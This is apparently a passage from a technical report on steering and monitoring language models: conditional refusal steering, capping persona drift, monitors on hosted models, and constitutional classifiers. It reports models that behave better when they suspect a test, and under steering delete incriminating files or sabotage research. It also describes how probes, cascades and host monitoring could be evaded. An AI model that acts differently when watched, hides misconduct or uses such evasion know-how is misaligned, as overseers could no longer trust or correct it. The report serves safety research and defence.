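Steering beat fine-tuning on the combined score, but putting example questions and answers in the prompt did better than either. Steering also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Its loss rose from 2.16 to 2.48, so the probability it gave the correct next token fell by about 27%, on a geometric average. Fine-tuning did not have this effect, partly because Li and colleagues mixed web text into the training.

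Steering worked better on Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. It raised the combined score from 32.5% to 65.1% when the researchers used half of the questions to find the directions. Steering did not harm factual knowledge on three other tests. On one of these, a broad multiple-choice exam called MMLU, LLaMA-7B's accuracy rose from 35.7% to 40.2%. But stronger steering made the model answer "I have no comment" more often, which is truthful but doesn't answer the question.

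The choice of direction mattered. In a separate comparison, steering along the line between the two averages gave a combined score of 42.3%, compared with 34.8% for the probes' own weights and 31.2% for random directions. A direction that works well for detecting a property may therefore work poorly for changing it.

### Steering only when a detector fires

Adding a refusal vector to every run makes a model refuse harmless requests too. In one example from Lee and colleagues, a steered model declined to name two countries that use the euro. Their solution, conditional activation steering, uses one vector to detect a type of prompt and another to change the reply:

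h′ = h + f(s)·α·v

Here s measures how closely the activations align with a "condition" vector. The function f is 1 if s passes a threshold and 0 otherwise, so the software adds the refusal vector v only once s passes the threshold, then keeps adding it for the rest of the reply. A probe could replace the condition vector.

To find the condition vector, Lee and colleagues compared 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts, covering 45 kinds of harm, with ordinary instructions. An automated search then chose the layer and threshold that best separated the two sets. They tested the result on 450 new harmful prompts and 500 new harmless ones:

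| Model | Harmful prompts refused, before | Harmful prompts refused, after | Harmless prompts refused, before | Harmless prompts refused, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% | 90.7% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% | 86.2% | 5.2% | 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% | 83.3% | 1.0% | 2.4% |

For comparison, two models with more safety training, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 2 13B, refused 76.2% and 88.4% of the harmful prompts and 2–3% of the harmless ones. This suggests that conditional steering can match safety training on such prompts, though the comparison isn't controlled because the models differ in other ways. Conditional steering increased refusals of harmless prompts by at most 2.2 percentage points. The harmful test prompts covered the same 45 kinds of harm as the training prompts, so the results are weak evidence of how well the method would handle unfamiliar kinds of attack.

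Lee and colleagues also reversed the test, so that a model refused any request that didn't resemble a permitted topic, such as health. This worked on kinds of request they hadn't used to build the condition vector, including gambling and malware. For most topics, the method restricted the model better than a prompt telling it to answer only questions on that topic. It worked best when the permitted topic was very different from the others.

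### Capping a drifting persona

A cap resembles conditional steering that uses one direction for both detection and correction. Its best-known use grew out of Anthropic's 2025 work on persona vectors, in which Chen and colleagues found directions for character traits. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues used similar methods to find a direction for the helpful assistant that a chat model normally plays.

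Researchers had three models play 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and answer the same 240 questions in each role under several different prompts. They then subtracted the average activations for the roles from the average for each model's default persona to get the assistant axis. Steering models away from the assistant end of this axis made them more likely to claim a human name or life history, and extreme steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

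Models also drift along this axis without any steering. In simulated conversations, they stayed close to the assistant end when users asked about coding and writing, but moved away from it when users discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. The further a model was from the assistant end in one turn, the more likely it was to comply with a harmful request in the next, with moderate correlations of 0.39 to 0.52.

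Since the danger here is a value that is too low, Lu and colleagues set a minimum instead of a maximum:

h′ = h − min(h·v − τ, 0)·v

If τ = 2 and h·v = 0.5, the formula adds 1.5 along v, but if h·v is already 3, it changes nothing. The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of values from their recorded responses, which was close to the average for the default persona. They applied the cap at 8 of 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

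The main test used 1,100 jailbreak prompts that tell the model to play a character willing to do harm. Without a cap, these prompts produced harmful responses 65–89% of the time, depending on the model. The cap cut the rate by nearly 60% with no overall loss on four tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some scores rose slightly. In a simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts, and capping mitigated this.

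These are good results for such a simple change, but a model that gave harmful responses to 80% of the prompts would still give them to about a third of the prompts. Lu and colleagues also seem to have picked the layers and threshold using the same tests, so the results may be somewhat worse on new ones. They compared the capped model only with the uncapped one, so we can't tell whether a system prompt or more training would have done as well.

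A limit that suits one kind of conversation may not suit another. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026), thresholds set in English did not transfer to other languages. If a model's normal replies in some language fall below the English minimum, the cap will constantly alter ordinary conversations in that language. Similarly, the Mahalanobis distance flagged nearly every harmless conversation in Swahili.

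### Steering a model that suspects a test

Anthropic has also steered models to learn how they might behave when they don't suspect a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did nothing wrong in 100 scenarios where it could have acted unethically in its own interest, such as by deleting evidence of its misconduct. But in over 80% of them it remarked that the scenario looked like a test, so its good behaviour might have depended on that suspicion.

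Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes an attempt to suppress the model's suspicion that it was being tested, using 14 vectors. Ten came from a sparse autoencoder and represented ideas like "fake or suspicious content". The other four each came from a single pair of prompts. In one pair, for example, one prompt describes the assistant as being tested and the other describes it as talking with a user. The researchers steered against one vector at a time, at every token.

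Every vector made the model mention tests less often. Some also led to misaligned actions. The rate was usually zero or 1–5% of scenarios, and at most 8–9%. Steering along ten random autoencoder features had a smaller effect on how often the model mentioned tests and produced no misaligned actions, which is good evidence that the content of the vectors mattered. Using the Jacobian lens to remove the words "fake" and "fictional" had a similar effect on the same model in the blackmail test, so the finding doesn't depend on one way of choosing directions.

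The random features had the same length as the ten chosen features, but the researchers did not standardise the lengths of the four vectors from prompt pairs, so the control was less exact for those four. The 8–9% is also the highest of 14 results, so it overstates the typical effect.

Steering raised Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned actions from zero to at most a few percent in 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, but the rate stayed at zero in scenarios about financial crime. Without steering, Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, misbehaved in about 11% of the original scenarios and over 40% of the sabotage scenarios. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests, but that the model had also improved in other ways.

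Steering may also have damaged the model's reasoning. In one case, the steered model deleted incriminating files without discussing whether it should. When the unsteered model misbehaves in these scenarios, it usually discusses this. Anthropic suggests that steering might have put the model into a mode where it took every available action, or might have made it reason less well. The researchers excluded garbled transcripts, but they tuned the steering strength by trial and error, and they say the field needs more systematic ways to measure such damage. They did not compare steering with a prompt that assured the model the scenario was real.

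Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, praises this experiment because simply subtracting the difference between the activations on two prompts was enough, whereas years of ambitious attempts to understand whole networks had produced little of practical use. The autoencoder features also worked, however. In longer simulated conversations, the feature for fake or suspicious content was one of the two vectors that most clearly increased several kinds of bad behaviour.

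For Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5, Anthropic used five control vectors made from pairs of sentences unrelated to testing, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. These are a better control for vectors made from prompt pairs. Suppressing awareness of tests again led to modest increases in several kinds of misaligned behaviour. But three measures of this awareness agreed only weakly, so a few directions may not capture all of it. Anthropic also reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions tests significantly more often than earlier models, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

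### Whether models notice the change

These experiments would be harder to interpret if a model could detect changes to its activations, because it might treat them as another sign that it was being tested. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven models to report when researchers had added a vector to their activations and which concept it represented. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of vectors for concepts it had not seen in training and named 71.2% of them correctly. It never reported a vector when there was none. Before this training, the models detected 0–8% of vectors.

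*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that some openly available models notice added vectors at moderate rates without false alarms. Certain features respond to the vector soon after the layer where it is added, then suppress other features that would otherwise lead the model to answer that it noticed nothing. Models that had only been pretrained lacked this mechanism. The two studies report different rates of noticing steering in models that weren't trained to do so, perhaps because they used different models and prompts.

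The trained models recognised vectors that pointed in roughly the same direction as the ones in their training, but missed most others. Both studies tested only added vectors, so they don't show whether models would notice a cap on activations.

Training models to detect steering did not help them resist it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa added vectors that pushed five models towards particular wrong answers. In Gemma 2 9B, the vectors produced the intended wrong answer 39.6% of the time after detection training, up from 14.1% before, and the other four models also became easier to steer. This is partly because strong steering often made the original models incoherent, while the trained models stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer.

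The training also badly damaged the models. Gemma's score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Reducing the size of the trained changes by a tenth raised it to 33.2% without reducing detection. Even without steering, Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests after the training, up from 1%. These results show that a model can learn to notice steering, but such damaged models are a poor guide to what a capable one might do with this ability.

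### Altering a run or stopping it

Steering makes a behaviour less likely, whereas stopping a reply prevents the rest of it. In the earlier example of a million requests, blocking every flagged request would stop 90 harmful replies but also deny answers to 9,999 harmless users. If steering prevented 60% of those 90 replies, 36 would get through, but the harmless users would still get answers, perhaps slightly worse ones. For instructions on making a weapon, 36 failures would be far too many. For a chatbot that gradually becomes too agreeable, steering is probably the better choice.

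Continuing also makes sense when an interruption would do harm. A person in crisis may be worse off if the conversation suddenly ends, so keeping the model in its normal persona is useful even if this sometimes fails. But when an agent is about to delete a database, the operator can hold the deletion for a person to review, which usually only causes a delay.

Before steering a deployed model, an operator should have a direction tested on the behaviour in question and know how much steering harms ordinary replies. The software should also record the monitor's score before it changes any activations. If it removes a direction first, a probe that reads the same direction at the same layer will score zero whatever the model is doing.

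Users may also object to steering that the operator doesn't disclose. Anthropic first planned to limit Fable 5's help with frontier AI development through hidden changes, possibly using steering vectors. Willison (2026), in *10th June 2026*, quotes the company's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and objects to a model that silently corrupts its replies. Anthropic dropped the plan after widespread protest, within 48 hours according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card*, and now openly passes these requests to an Opus model. Hidden steering raises a question of honesty and also makes false alarms harder to find. Users can complain when a harmless request triggers a visible fallback, but they may never learn that steering made an answer subtly worse.

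Steering is least suitable when a detector finds an anomaly that nobody can explain, because an anomaly score doesn't identify the behaviour that needs to change. In the earlier example with two correlated numbers, the point (1, −1) had a Mahalanobis distance of about 4.5. Moving it to either (1, 1) or (−1, −1) would reduce the distance to about 1.0. These points are opposites, and the score can't be used to choose between them. Moving the activations to the average of the trusted set would reduce the distance to zero, but it would also erase much of what the model had computed about the request.

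The detector based on weight changes doesn't provide a steering direction, because its score comes from correlations between losses rather than a position in activation space. An operator could steer the model towards refusal without understanding the anomaly, but this is less reliable than stopping it directly. It would be better to hold the reply or action, save the activations, and have a person or another model examine the case. A tool that translates activations into words might suggest what was unusual. If further tests confirmed the explanation, researchers could collect contrasting examples and look for a steering direction to use next time.

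## Monitoring a model that someone else hosts

Most of the methods described so far read or change a model's activations, and only someone who controls the running model can do that. Many organisations that depend on a language model don't run it themselves. Suppose a bank builds an agent on another company's model and wants to know, before each transfer, whether the agent is obeying instructions hidden in an email. The bank can't use even a good probe for this unless the host cooperates.

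### Who can read, stop and see

| Arrangement | Who can read activations | Who can stop a run | Who sees the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer uses the developer's interface | Developer | Developer; the customer can discard the reply or refuse to carry out a tool call | Developer and customer |
| Developer's model on another company's cloud | Whoever operates the serving software | The same party; the cloud company can also shut down the machines | Customer, plus the developer, the cloud company or both, depending on the contract |
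| Open weights on rented machines | Customer | Customer; the machines' owner can also shut them down | Customer; the machines' owner might be able to read their memory |
| Outside evaluator | Developer, and the evaluator if the developer agrees | Developer; the evaluator can end its own tests | Both see the evaluator's tests; users' data only if the developer shares it |

In the first arrangement, the customer only sends and receives text. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) note in *NNsight and NDIF* that commercial interfaces don't provide activations or gradients. The developer may run its own monitors, as Anthropic does with Fable 5, but the customer sees only their effects, such as a refusal. The bank's own software still carries out the agent's tool calls, so the bank can hold a transfer for review without access to the model's internals.

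The second arrangement is the hardest to generalize about, because the developer might run the model on rented machines or let the cloud company run it. The contract has to specify who may read activations, who keeps the prompts and who responds to alarms. A customer can't assume that a model comes with the same monitors on every cloud.

A customer has the most freedom with open weights, provided it rents bare machines and installs its own serving software. If it instead buys answers from a company that hosts an open model, it is in the first arrangement again, except that it can download the same weights and run the text through them itself.

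An evaluator usually wants to examine a model rather than guard live traffic. The evaluator may therefore need more kinds of access, such as steering, than a customer does, but only for a limited time and on its own test prompts.

### What the host has to provide

To run the bank's probe, the host would need to supply:

- a hook, which is code in the serving software that reads or changes activations at a chosen point
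- a place to run the monitor, preferably on the GPU that already holds the activations
- a channel that delivers each alarm, with the request it belongs to, to someone who can act on it
- the power to hold a reply or tool call until the monitor has finished
- notice of any change to the model, its numerical precision or the serving software, with time to test the probe again
- logs of the exact tokens, the versions of the model and monitor, the score, the threshold and the action taken

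The host and the customer also have to agree on what happens when the monitor fails. A chat service might continue without it, while the bank would probably want to hold every transfer.

A hook has to match how the serving software stores activations. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, keeps the residual stream as two tensors (arrays of numbers), so *VERS* (2026), a study of steering, had to edit their sum. A probe trained on the full residual stream would give meaningless scores if the hook passed it only one of the two.

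### Moving the activations or moving the monitor

The bank could ask the host to export activations, or it could send the host its monitor. Take a model whose residual stream has 8,192 numbers per token, with 80 layers and two bytes per number. One layer produces 8,192 × 2 = 16,384 bytes per token, or about 16 KB:

| | One layer | All 80 layers |
|---|---|---|
| One token | 16 KB | 1.3 MB |
| One second, at 10,000 tokens a second | 164 MB | 13 GB |
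| One day at that rate | 14 TB | 1.1 PB |

The assumed rate is modest compared with the tens of thousands of tokens per second that Goodfire's *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* says are needed for practical interpretability work on a large frontier model.

A linear probe for one layer has 8,192 weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 16 KB, the same as one token's activations at that layer. The bank sends the probe once, and if it returns a four-byte score for every token, the host exports 40 KB a second instead of 164 MB. Sending the monitor makes sense even when it is a whole language model. A 70-billion-parameter monitor takes up 140 GB at two bytes per weight, and exporting a single layer's activations would exceed that in about 14 minutes, though the host would still need enough GPUs to run the monitor.

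Exporting activations can be practical when a monitor reads very little. A probe that needs only the last token before each transfer requires 16 KB per transfer, which any network can carry. The remaining objections are about privacy and protecting the weights.

Even moving activations from a GPU to the main memory of the same machine can become a bottleneck. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, built a system that copies activations into a buffer on the GPU and moves them out in the background. It slowed batch processing by 0.4–6.8% and live serving under moderate load by about 6%. But when they recorded all 325 available points while the model read prompts, activations filled the buffer faster than the connection could move them out. The overhead rose to 575–726%, and a larger buffer delayed the slowdown but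 didn't prevent it.

Once the buffer is full, the system can either make the model wait or leave some requests unrecorded. Leaving requests unrecorded is reasonable for research, but a safety monitor that did so would miss some requests when traffic is heaviest, and an attacker might be able to create that traffic.

Running the monitor on the GPU avoids most of this. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) builds monitors into vLLM and typically sends out only a few bytes per request. Across nine applications and four models, it reduced throughput by an average of 1.84%. Running six applications together reduced it by 9.7%. Heavier tools add more overhead. Sparse autoencoders on five layers increased the average time between tokens by 13.5–42.8%.

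Sending data to a remote monitor also adds delay. In tests by Yu and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B took about 7 milliseconds per token. If a round trip to the monitor took 50 milliseconds, waiting for it after every token would make the reply about eight times slower. Waiting once every 50 tokens would add only 1 millisecond per token on average. If the host didn't wait, about seven more tokens would appear before an alarm could stop the reply. A single 50-millisecond wait before a bank transfer would hardly matter.

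### Tools that send the experiment to the model

Researchers can already send experiments to a hosted model using NNsight, a Python library, and the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a shared research service. The researcher writes ordinary code that refers to the model's internal values. NNsight turns this code into an "intervention graph", which lists the operations to perform and where in the model's computation to perform them. NDIF runs the graph on a model it has already loaded and returns only the values the researcher asked to save.

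In one example, the graph sets three numbers inside layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B to 10, and the model completes "The truth is the" with a word like "lie" instead of "truth". A probe could run the same way and return a single score.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with Petals, a system that spreads a model across volunteers' computers. The two were about equally fast at ordinary inference over a connection of about 60 MB per second. NDIF was much faster when the experiment changed activations, because Petals had to send them to the user's computer and back.

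The graph also makes it safer for several people to share one model. Garçon, an internal tool at Anthropic, lets researchers run arbitrary code, so each user needs a separate copy of the model. NDIF gives users no direct access to the weights, and the model's provider decides who may use it. But NDIF is a research service for open-weight models, and it doesn't monitor a company's live traffic or give access to closed models such as Claude.

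Flexible research tools can also be slow. Blum and colleagues found that steering one layer with NNsight increased the average time between tokens by 154%, compared with 1.2% for their own system. Serving software normally records a fixed sequence of GPU operations and replays it without involving the main processor, but a hook written in ordinary Python interrupts the replay.

These comparisons go out of date quickly. In one test, the UK AI Security Institute's *vLLM-Lens* was 10.6 times faster than the current vLLM version of NNsight, but a provisional test on a single GPU showed no speed difference between *vLLM-Lens* and a forthcoming version of NNsight.

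### Activation access in vLLM

vLLM now has a built-in way to save activations, which its developers added mainly to train small "draft" models that speed up generation. Schmitt-Ulms, in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, calculates that four layers of an 8-billion-parameter model produce 268 MB for a text of about 8,000 tokens, too much to return in an ordinary response. The software writes them to files on the server instead.

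The first version of vLLM's hidden state extraction saved only the prompt's activations. According to vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction*, the current version can also save the reply's activations if the operator turns off chunked prefill, which processes long prompts in pieces. The documentation also warns operators to let only trusted clients choose where to save files, because a client could otherwise write anywhere on the server. Hidden state extraction only supplies the activations, so the operator still has to add the probe, the alarm and a way to hold the reply.

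Caching also complicates monitoring. When many requests begin with the same instructions, the server can reuse the cached keys and values from an earlier request. It then doesn't recompute the residual stream for those tokens, so an ordinary hook can't capture it. vLLM's built-in feature handles this by storing activations in the same kind of memory as the cache. Blum and colleagues' system can't yet run different monitors on requests that share a cached opening.

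IBM's plug-in comes closer to what the bank needs. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) includes a probe that reads the last prompt token before an agent acts and estimates whether the agent's next action will follow instructions planted in a tool result. Ko and colleagues present the probe as a demonstration and give no error rates. Yu and colleagues found an earlier version of the plug-in unusable, with the first token taking 10–15 times as long to appear even at one request per second. Version 1 keeps vLLM's fast replay by default, and Ko and colleagues describe the remaining overhead as small.

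*vLLM-Lens* returns activations to the client along with the reply and can also steer the model. It was about 20% slower than plain vLLM when it extracted activations from one layer for every token.

### Models split across machines

Large models don't fit on one GPU, so hosts split them across several. If each machine holds different layers, a hook for layer 40 has to run on the machine that holds layer 40. If the GPUs instead share the work within each layer, they add up their partial results, and each then has the complete residual-stream vector. *vLLM-Lens* can therefore read the vector from one GPU. To steer, it has to make the same change on every GPU, or their copies of the vector would no longer match.

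Some internal values stay split across GPUs. Yu and colleagues have each GPU label its part so that other software can reassemble the whole later. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) also describes capturing activations from split models in the same pass that generates the reply.

Model size no longer seems to be a serious barrier. *vLLM-Lens* ran three lie-detection probes on 371 conversations with Kimi K2.5, a trillion-parameter model, in under four and a half minutes on four machines.

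Serving software also mixes tokens from many requests into each batch. A hook must track which request each token belongs to, because a mistake could attach one customer's alarm to another's conversation or steer the wrong reply.

### The same probe under different settings

A customer may train a probe on its own machines and then send it to a host that uses different batch sizes or numerical precision. These settings slightly change the activations because computers round their results. When the batch size changes, a GPU may add the same numbers in a different order, which can change the rounded sum. With three significant digits, for example, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding 0.4 + 0.4 first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

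Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured how much this affects probes. He trained 768 of them on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, to classify film reviews and spam messages. The tests used batches of 4, 8 and 16 and three numerical formats: one with 32 bits per number and two with 16. For each pair of settings, he counted how often a probe changed its verdict on the same example:

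| Token the probe reads | All examples | Examples where the two replies matched | Examples where the replies diverged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% |
| 5th token of the reply | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% |
| 10th token of the reply | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% |
| 20th token of the reply | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% |

The probes were stable when they read the same text. When a verdict changed, it was usually because the reply had changed, even though the models always chose their most likely next token. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can decide between them, and the rest of the reply may then differ. With bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, changing only the batch size caused the two runs to diverge by the 20th token in 25% of cases.

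Most of these changes cancelled out in overall accuracy because they went in both directions. At the 20th token, accuracy differed by an average of only 0.31 percentage points, although 2.76% of verdicts had changed. In the 32-bit format, changing the batch size changed no verdicts in 201,960 comparisons.

One model, Gemma 3 4B, failed completely in float16, the other 16-bit format. Its activations exceeded 65,504, the largest number float16 can represent, and became invalid. A host should treat an invalid reading as a monitor failure, not as a low score.

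These results are reassuring for a bank that wants to move a prompt probe to another company's servers. But the tasks were easy, the batches were small for a commercial service, and safety monitors often use stricter thresholds that leave less room for error. The bank should count how many of the probe's verdicts change on its own test cases under the host's settings. If it later wants to check an alarm, it should run the recorded tokens through the model instead of generating the reply again.

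### Re-reading the text with another model

Recording tokens takes far less space than recording activations. At four bytes per token, a 10,000-token conversation takes up 40 KB, compared with about 13 GB for the activations at all 80 layers of the example model. The October 2026 study by Oldfield and colleagues suggests that monitors lose little performance when only the tokens are saved. Monitors performed almost as well using a replay of the exact prompt and answer as they did using the cache from the live run. In the study's main comparison, even changing the format of the text reduced performance very little.

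This helps a customer using open weights, who can replay the text on a second copy of the model. It doesn't show that a bank could monitor a closed model by running a different model locally, because every comparison in the study used the same model that produced the answer.

A different model, like the guard model that Feng and colleagues tested, can still recognise properties of the text, such as a request for malware. But its activations can't directly show why the hosted model gave an answer, which is the information that matters for mechanistic anomaly detection.

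Oldfield and colleagues found that the original computation helped more where rewording a question changed the model's behaviour. A substitute that is sensitive to different wording would probably do worse in those cases. They also cite earlier work on predicting whether a model will answer correctly, in which questions that only one of two models got right could reveal differences between probes on the model's own activations and probes on the other model's.

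A customer may have another option if the host's interface returns the probabilities of possible answers. In the same study, a simple score based on how strongly the model preferred the hinted answer had an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.96 without using activations. But its AUROC was up to 0.275 lower on cases that were sensitive to wording than on the others. The study used one-word answers, so it is also unclear whether the method would work for an agent that writes long plans and calls several tools.

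### Privacy and the protection of weights

Activations can reveal the text that produced them. Karvonen and colleagues trained their activation oracles partly by having them predict the words around an activation. A host that stores or exports activations should therefore protect them as carefully as it protects the conversations. If the monitor runs beside the model, the company that built the monitor can receive alarms without receiving users' data.

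This arrangement exposes the monitor to the host instead. That may be a problem if the bank's probe is a trade secret, or if the bank wants to check the host's own behaviour. An attacker who got a copy of the probe could also test prompts against it in advance.

Developers have reasons to limit access to activations even for honest customers. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that companies may want to keep their weights secret for business or safety reasons, and internal values can help someone reconstruct weights. If a customer could record what goes into and comes out of a weight matrix with 8,192 inputs, 8,192 independent examples would be enough to solve for the whole matrix, apart from rounding errors. Recording only the residual stream reveals less, but a competitor could still use it to train an imitation of the model.

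A host can reduce these risks by returning only a score, limiting the number of queries and approving each monitor before it runs. Approval is needed because a program submitted as a monitor could copy activations out a few bytes at a time. Sharing a GPU adds another risk. Blum and colleagues say that their prototype doesn't strictly isolate the memory of different monitors or check that custom GPU code is compatible with the fast replay, and that a production system would need to do both.

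### Proof that the agreed model and monitor ran

A customer who receives only text can't easily tell which model wrote it. Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, give the example of a dishonest host that replaces an expensive model with a cheaper one. Such a swap could also make a probe useless, because the probe's weights are specific to the original model. Auditors likewise need to know whether the model in use is the one that outsiders evaluated or a modified version (*AViD Workshop 2026*, 2026).

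The simplest check is to run a sample of recorded conversations through the agreed model and compare the results. The checker needs the weights and must either match the host's hardware and software settings or allow for rounding differences. A large allowance could let a slightly altered model pass.

Cryptographic proofs can show that a computation was correct without revealing the weights. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) report that full proofs take hundreds of seconds per query, and they propose a lighter check. That delay might be acceptable for an occasional audit, but not for a chat service.

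Another approach uses confidential computing, in which the hardware encrypts a program's memory and can produce a signed record of the software it loaded. The encryption can protect data from the machines' owner, and the record can help identify the model. Some commercial hosts already offer related checks. Tinfoil (2026) says its customers can verify on each request that the company is using a particular, unaltered set of weights.

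In an October 2026 update, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reports a prototype that works on the company's live systems and confirms whether a particular set of weights produced an output. The company also began signing all its internal token traffic, which has revealed one rare and harmless integrity fault. A signature can show that nobody altered the tokens after signing, but it can't by itself show that the right model produced them. Anthropic first called the project "provable inference" but now calls it "inference verification", because it thinks other methods can also give high assurance.

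The update describes a prototype, not a service that lets customers or auditors verify outputs for themselves. The project also aims to protect the model from tampering, so the company has its own reasons to continue it.

A host could prove that it ran the agreed model and still skip the monitoring probe, raise its threshold or ignore its alarms. A stronger system would include the monitor's weights, threshold and response rule in the same signed record as the model, and attach the monitor's signed score to each reply.

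A customer can also check whether the host is running the monitor by sending cases that should reliably trigger an alarm. If the host skips the monitor on a random 10% of requests, the chance that 29 such tests all raise alarms is 0.9^29, or just under 5%. This works only if the host can't recognise the tests, and it doesn't measure how well the monitor catches unfamiliar attacks.

### Internal access for auditors

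Casper, Ezell and colleagues make the main case for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). At the time, outside audits of leading models relied mostly on sending prompts and reading replies. Casper and colleagues argue that access to weights, activations and gradients would let auditors find stronger attacks, examine the model's mechanisms and fine-tune it to reveal hidden abilities. They also recommend giving auditors information about how the developer trained, tested and deployed the model. At a minimum, they want auditors to state what access they had, so that readers can judge how much it means when an audit finds no problems.

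Later work by developers supports this argument. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, the model misbehaved in some scenarios where it had previously done nothing wrong. An evaluator who could only send prompts could not have run that experiment. But most of the examples come from developers examining their own models, so they don't show how much outside auditors would find in a limited time.

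Developers worry that deeper access could expose weights, trade secrets or users' data. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also caution that tools for studying a model's internals could help people exploit its weaknesses. These risks are good reasons to control access, but they don't require developers to refuse it completely. Casper and colleagues discuss technical, physical and legal safeguards, such as controlled interfaces, secure sites and contracts. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say companies could support their system while keeping model weights secret.

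If the developer has to approve every experiment an auditor runs through a controlled interface, the developer learns what the auditor is looking for and could prepare for it or refuse the most revealing tests. One compromise is to agree in advance on the kinds of operation an auditor may run, limit how much data can leave the developer's systems, and have someone independent review any refusal.

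Anthropic says it recently committed to embedding independent evaluators, with deeper access to its models and internal information than outside evaluators typically get. It is unclear from the commitment whether this access includes activations. The company plans to publish a proposal by December 15, 2026, on how governments could support such access, covering who pays the evaluators, what they need to see and how to protect their independence.

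## What monitors in service have shown

Most of what outsiders know about monitors in service comes from the companies that run them, along with a few visits by outside evaluators. These accounts cover four kinds of use:

| Use | Example | What the monitor reads |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Goodfire's probes for cheating by open-weight agents | Activations |
| Checks before release | Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 | Activations translated into text |
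| Customer traffic | Anthropic's classifiers for weapons requests | Activations, then the text of suspicious exchanges |
| A company's own agents | OpenAI's misalignment monitor | Written reasoning and actions |

A missed case can do immediate damage on live traffic, whereas in research it does little harm. Google's probes for detecting cyber misuse of Gemini also run on customer traffic, but the error rates described earlier come from test sets.

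### Anthropic's classifiers for weapons requests

Anthropic's first "constitutional classifiers" were separate language models that checked prompts and replies. According to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, these first versions increased compute use by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points.

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested whether a classifier could reuse activations that the main model had already computed. They trained classifiers on about 70,000 machine-written prompts, half of which were attempts to get information about building biological weapons. A linear probe with a moving average worked about as well as a separate classifier that used 2% of the main model's compute. Retraining a copy of the main model's last layer as a classifier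 worked slightly better than a separate classifier that used 25% of that compute.

They also put these classifiers in front of a much larger one. The cost of such a cascade on harmless traffic is

C = C_1 + f·C_2

where C_1 is the cost of the first check, C_2 is the cost of the second, and f is the share of harmless cases that the first check passes on. Using a probe or the retrained layer as the first check cut the cost by more than a factor of ten with little loss of accuracy. Some cascades even did slightly better than the large classifier alone, probably because the two classifiers raised false alarms on different prompts.

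Some of the attacks in these tests came from people who had been trying to fool other classifiers and knew nothing about the probes. An attacker who targeted the cascade could look for prompts that the probe scores as harmless, and those prompts would never reach the stronger classifier.

In 2026, Cunningham and colleagues built a complete monitoring system and had people attack it. A linear probe screens every exchange, and a separate classifier examines the suspicious ones. On one open model, a probe that reads every layer needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. Probes that read fewer layers did worse.

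United Nations University's *From catching bad words to understanding bad intent* reports that the probe passes about 5.5% of exchanges on to a second classifier. The final score gives the probe a weight of 55% and the second classifier 45%.

The formula shows why this takes little compute. Suppose the probe uses 0.1% of the main model's compute and the second classifier uses 25%, two of the illustrative figures from the 2025 study. If 5.5% of exchanges go to the second check, the total is 0.1 + 0.055 × 25, or about 1.5%. Anthropic reports about 1% for the real system. Cunningham and colleagues also describe a 40-fold reduction in compute, but that is relative to a single classifier that reads every whole exchange.

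The refusal rate on production traffic was 0.05%. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that got answers to all eight target questions as detailed as an undefended model would give. A public contest against the older classifiers had produced one. The failure to find one in the later attacks is strong evidence against universal jailbreaks, but an attack that got detailed answers to only two of the eight questions would not have counted as a success, even though someone building a weapon might need only those two.

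### Traffic that no monitor read

A classifier's error rates apply only to the traffic it runs on. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not run on conversations with its contractors for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this in its August 2026 risk report. *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's commentary on that report, also lists an instance of unmonitored agents having access to sensitive resources.

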